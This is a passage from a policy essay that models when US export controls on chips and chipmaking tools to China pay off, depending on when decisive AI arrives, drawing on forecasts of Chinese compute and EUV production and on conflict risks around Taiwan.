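If export controls halve China's compute now but raise it by a quarter later, the break-even probability, p, is 24%. By this formula, the controls are worthwhile if decisive AI has a greater than 24% chance of arriving while they still reduce China's compute. If the controls instead double China's later compute, p rises to 50%. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula ignores the controls' other downsides, such as lost sales and the risk of conflict.

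Much of the disagreement is about b. Bresnick believes China would pursue self-sufficiency just as hard without the controls. In that case b is close to 1, and the controls do little harm however late decisive AI comes. He still calls them a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time. Critics who think the controls created a protected market for Huawei and the Chinese toolmakers are in effect arguing that b is larger. Controls on chipmaking tools again look better than controls on chips, because they also lower b.

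Forecasts of Chinese production give some idea of how long the controls might bind. With only Chinese memory, Huawei would make about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. Low, Turner and Dean don't expect large-scale production on Chinese EUV machines before 2037. If decisive AI arrives before 2030, it will come while the controls are most effective. If it arrives around 2040, China may have a complete industry of its own, and American companies will have lost more than a decade of sales there.

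An early date also makes the controls more dangerous. Before 2030, China would have the strongest reason to fear being shut out, its mineral embargo would be hardest to work around, and TSMC would still make most of America's AI chips within range of Chinese missiles.
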